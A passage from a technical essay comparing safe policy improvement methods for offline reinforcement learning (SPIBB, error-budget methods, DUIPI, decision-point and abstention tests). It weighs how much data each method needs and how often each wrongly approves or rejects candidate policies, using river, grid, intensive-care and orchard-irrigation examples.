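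The researchers first required a guarantee that the new policy would score at least 21.5, which is 8 below the baseline. This weak requirement rules out little more than paddling at random. Even so, they calculated that SPIBB would need a threshold of 1,832,114 records, although their formula gives about 2.07 million with the 5% failure probability they state. They left SPIBB out of the test because it would always have returned the baseline without far more than 10 million records.

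They did test two other methods. One is a corrected form of Nadjahi and colleagues' error-budget method, with two ways of measuring the error. The other, DUIPI, estimates the uncertainty in each action's value and subtracts a multiple of it. The table gives the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

| Recorded steps | Error budget from record counts | Error budget that also uses the variance | DUIPI | Lower bound that DUIPI reports |
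|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The error-budget methods guaranteed only 21.5 throughout. Halving the tolerance to 4 lowered the worst-1% score at a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9 for the simpler version and from 35.4 to 33.2 for the other.

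DUIPI's bound reaches the baseline's score at 100,000 steps, or 800 records per action and state on average. At 500,000 steps it certifies a large improvement. This is far less data than two million records for each action, but the certificate is only approximate, because DUIPI assumes that values follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them. Every method's bound held in all the runs, although the researchers had allowed for failures in 1% of them. The bounds are therefore more cautious than the operator asked for, which leads it to reject more improvements.

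A fleet of 2,000 orchards would collect 500,000 nightly records in 250 nights, so the manufacturer might have enough data within two seasons if its problem were as simple as the river problem. The manufacturer would also have to have its controllers apply a random amount of water every fifth night, and few growers would agree to that.

Scholl and colleagues corrected the error-budget method because its original guarantee doesn't hold. Nadjahi and colleagues had assumed that uncertainty grows by at most a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. This assumption can fail when a state leads with equal probability to one of n end states. Each end state has about 1/n as many records as the first state, so its error is about √n times as large. If γ is above 0.71, two end states are enough to break the assumption. In the random environments that researchers use to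 test these methods, it never held for all states and actions when γ was above 0.6.

Scholl and colleagues also ran a separate comparison in which they tuned each method for performance, and the uncorrected method nevertheless did slightly better than the corrected one. The best settings for both included a nominal failure probability of 100%, so the researchers got their safest results by ignoring the guarantee. Several cautious methods again had higher mean performance than ordinary training. Methods that penalise uncertain actions had the highest means, but methods that restrict how far the policy can change were usually safer when data were scarce.

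### Changing only well-recorded decisions

A guarantee needs less data if it covers fewer decisions. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, propose a method that looks for a small number of changes it can support well:

1. In each state, find the actions with at least N∧ records.
2. Keep those whose average recorded return is at least as high as the average for the state as a whole.
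3. Where at least one action remains, treat the state as a decision point. Everywhere else, defer to the old policy.
4. Choose among the remaining actions, planning from one decision point to the next.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the old one by at most

[V_max/(1 − γ)] × √[log(C/δ)/N∧],

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ records. If all 100 pairs on the five-by-five grid qualify, a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 304,000 records of each. That is less than a hundredth of the 32.8 million for SPIBB. Much of the saving comes from estimating one average return for each action instead of the probability of every possible next state, which removes the term 2^|X|. It is still about 15,000 times the threshold of 20 that worked in the SPIBB experiments.

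Unlike SPIBB, Sharma and colleagues' method doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities, because it can let the old policy choose the action. In their tests on a ten-by-ten grid, SPIBB's worst runs became considerably worse when it had to estimate those probabilities from the data. Their method improved the worst runs and matched the other methods on average.

The grid suited the method, however, because the data came from a "careless" expert that acted perfectly except in a few states, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. A method that looks for a few clear mistakes should do well against such an expert, but it might find nothing to change if the expert were slightly wrong everywhere.

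Sharma and colleagues also used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. With a threshold of 50 similar records, the policy deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method in the comparison with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. The changes were few enough that a doctor could realistically review them before anyone adopted them.

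This is closer to practice than a grid, but the researchers estimated the policy's value from the old records and did not treat any patients with it. Such estimates are more reliable for a policy that rarely departs from what doctors did, but they can still be wrong because doctors also respond to things the records leave out. If doctors tend to give a drug to patients who look stronger than their charts suggest, the drug will seem better than it is, and more records of the same kind will not correct the error.

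### Finding an improvement or finding the best policy

The 8.2 million records are enough to guarantee that the new policy is within 0.1 of the best possible one, which is more than most operators need. A manufacturer considering an update only has to know that the new policy beats the current one.

Finding the best update can take far more data than finding one that improves on the current policy. Suppose two new watering amounts would raise the average return by 0.50 and 0.45, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. At the 5% level, it takes about 22 trials of each amount to tell the better one from the current amount, but about 2,200 to tell the two new amounts apart. A manufacturer that insists on finding the better of the two would need a hundred times the data to gain another 0.05.

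The saving shrinks when improvements are rare. If only one change in a thousand helps, the manufacturer must test many useless changes to find it either way. The saving is largest when the old policy has several obvious faults, which is also when ordinary training is least likely to do harm.

### How many good candidates a test rejects

In the grid experiment, Laroche and colleagues also tried the safety tests from two of the rival methods. One of these methods optimises for the worst plausible environment. Its test rejected the new policy and kept the baseline for every dataset with fewer than 50,000 crossings. This did little harm, because the method's candidate policies were usually bad. They stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

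The reward-reducing method better illustrates the disadvantage a strict test can have. Its test also rejected every candidate, but with κ at 0.003 those candidates were among the best on average. The test prevented a few disasters on small datasets but also rejected a great many good policies, including those from larger datasets where disasters had become rare.

The held-out test from Thomas and colleagues did somewhat better, but only at a lower confidence level than usual. Laroche and colleagues tried levels from 90% down to zero and found the best compromise at 10%. Under their formula, a 10% "lower bound" is above the estimate, so it is no longer cautious. They could choose this level because they knew the true returns, but an operator choosing it in advance would have trouble justifying it.

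*Policy Learning with Abstention* compares tests by how often they approve a harmful policy and how often they approve an improvement. Its algorithm gives the learner a small bonus for abstaining, and the learner abstains more when the bonus is larger. Five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20, produce up to five candidate policies. The algorithm tests them in order, each at the 1% level so that the total risk stays at 5%, and adopts the first that passes.

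The data simulate people with five characteristics, two of which determine whether the treatment helps. The researchers varied the noise, the quality of the baseline and the number of records (200 to 5,000). Harmful approvals stayed at or below 5%. With 500 records or fewer, a simpler procedure that tests one candidate with no abstentions performed better than the abstaining algorithm. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining algorithm found improvements most often, and its approved policies had the largest average gain. It also beat two versions of the test from Thomas and colleagues.

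A calculation suggests why. Suppose a candidate changes every decision, but the change raises the return by 0.5 in only a fifth of cases and has no effect in the rest. Each changed decision also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average gain is 0.1, and a typical estimate needs about 280 records to pass a 5% test. A candidate that changes only the useful fifth has the same average gain but much less noise, so it needs about 65. Testing it at the 1% level doubles that to about 130, still less than half of what the first candidate needs at 5%. With very few records, though, there isn't enough data to identify which fifth to change, so the stricter level only makes the test harder to pass.

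Partial updates can therefore pass with much less data. But every policy in this comparison had to pass a test, so the experiment doesn't measure how often untested policies would have done harm.

### Measuring the rates in real deployments

Real operators could measure all of this, but only by running candidates they would normally reject. The stroke-trial records are one of the few cases with real outcomes. Zhou and colleagues estimated a harm rate of about one half there, but that rate does not show how large the losses were.

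OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that a candidate can pass a user trial and still be worse. But we can't estimate rates from individual failures like this one, because we don't know how many of the company's other updates were worse or how many good ones it held back.

The most direct way to measure both rates would be to install every candidate, including those that failed the test, for a small random share of users or orchards and compare it with the baseline there. The share of all candidates that turn out worse is the harm rate without a test. The share of the better candidates that had failed the test is the rate of wrong rejections. The operator could also rerun the test on smaller and smaller parts of its logs to find how much data the test needs before most of the better candidates pass.

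An operator would need about 140 candidates to estimate a harm rate of about 10% to within five percentage points. A service like Cursor Tab, with a cycle of up to two hours, could produce that many in about 12 days. The irrigation manufacturer could perhaps try ten candidates a season in groups of 200 orchards, so it would need 14 seasons, or more if each fair test takes two seasons. Even then, with 200 orchards in a group, the manufacturer could detect a loss of $3 a day but not one of 50 cents.

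The growers who received the rejected candidates would also be at risk, because the test may have been right to reject them. A manufacturer could limit this risk by trying only candidates that failed narrowly. It would then learn whether its threshold is slightly too strict, which is what it has to decide, but not what would happen without a test.
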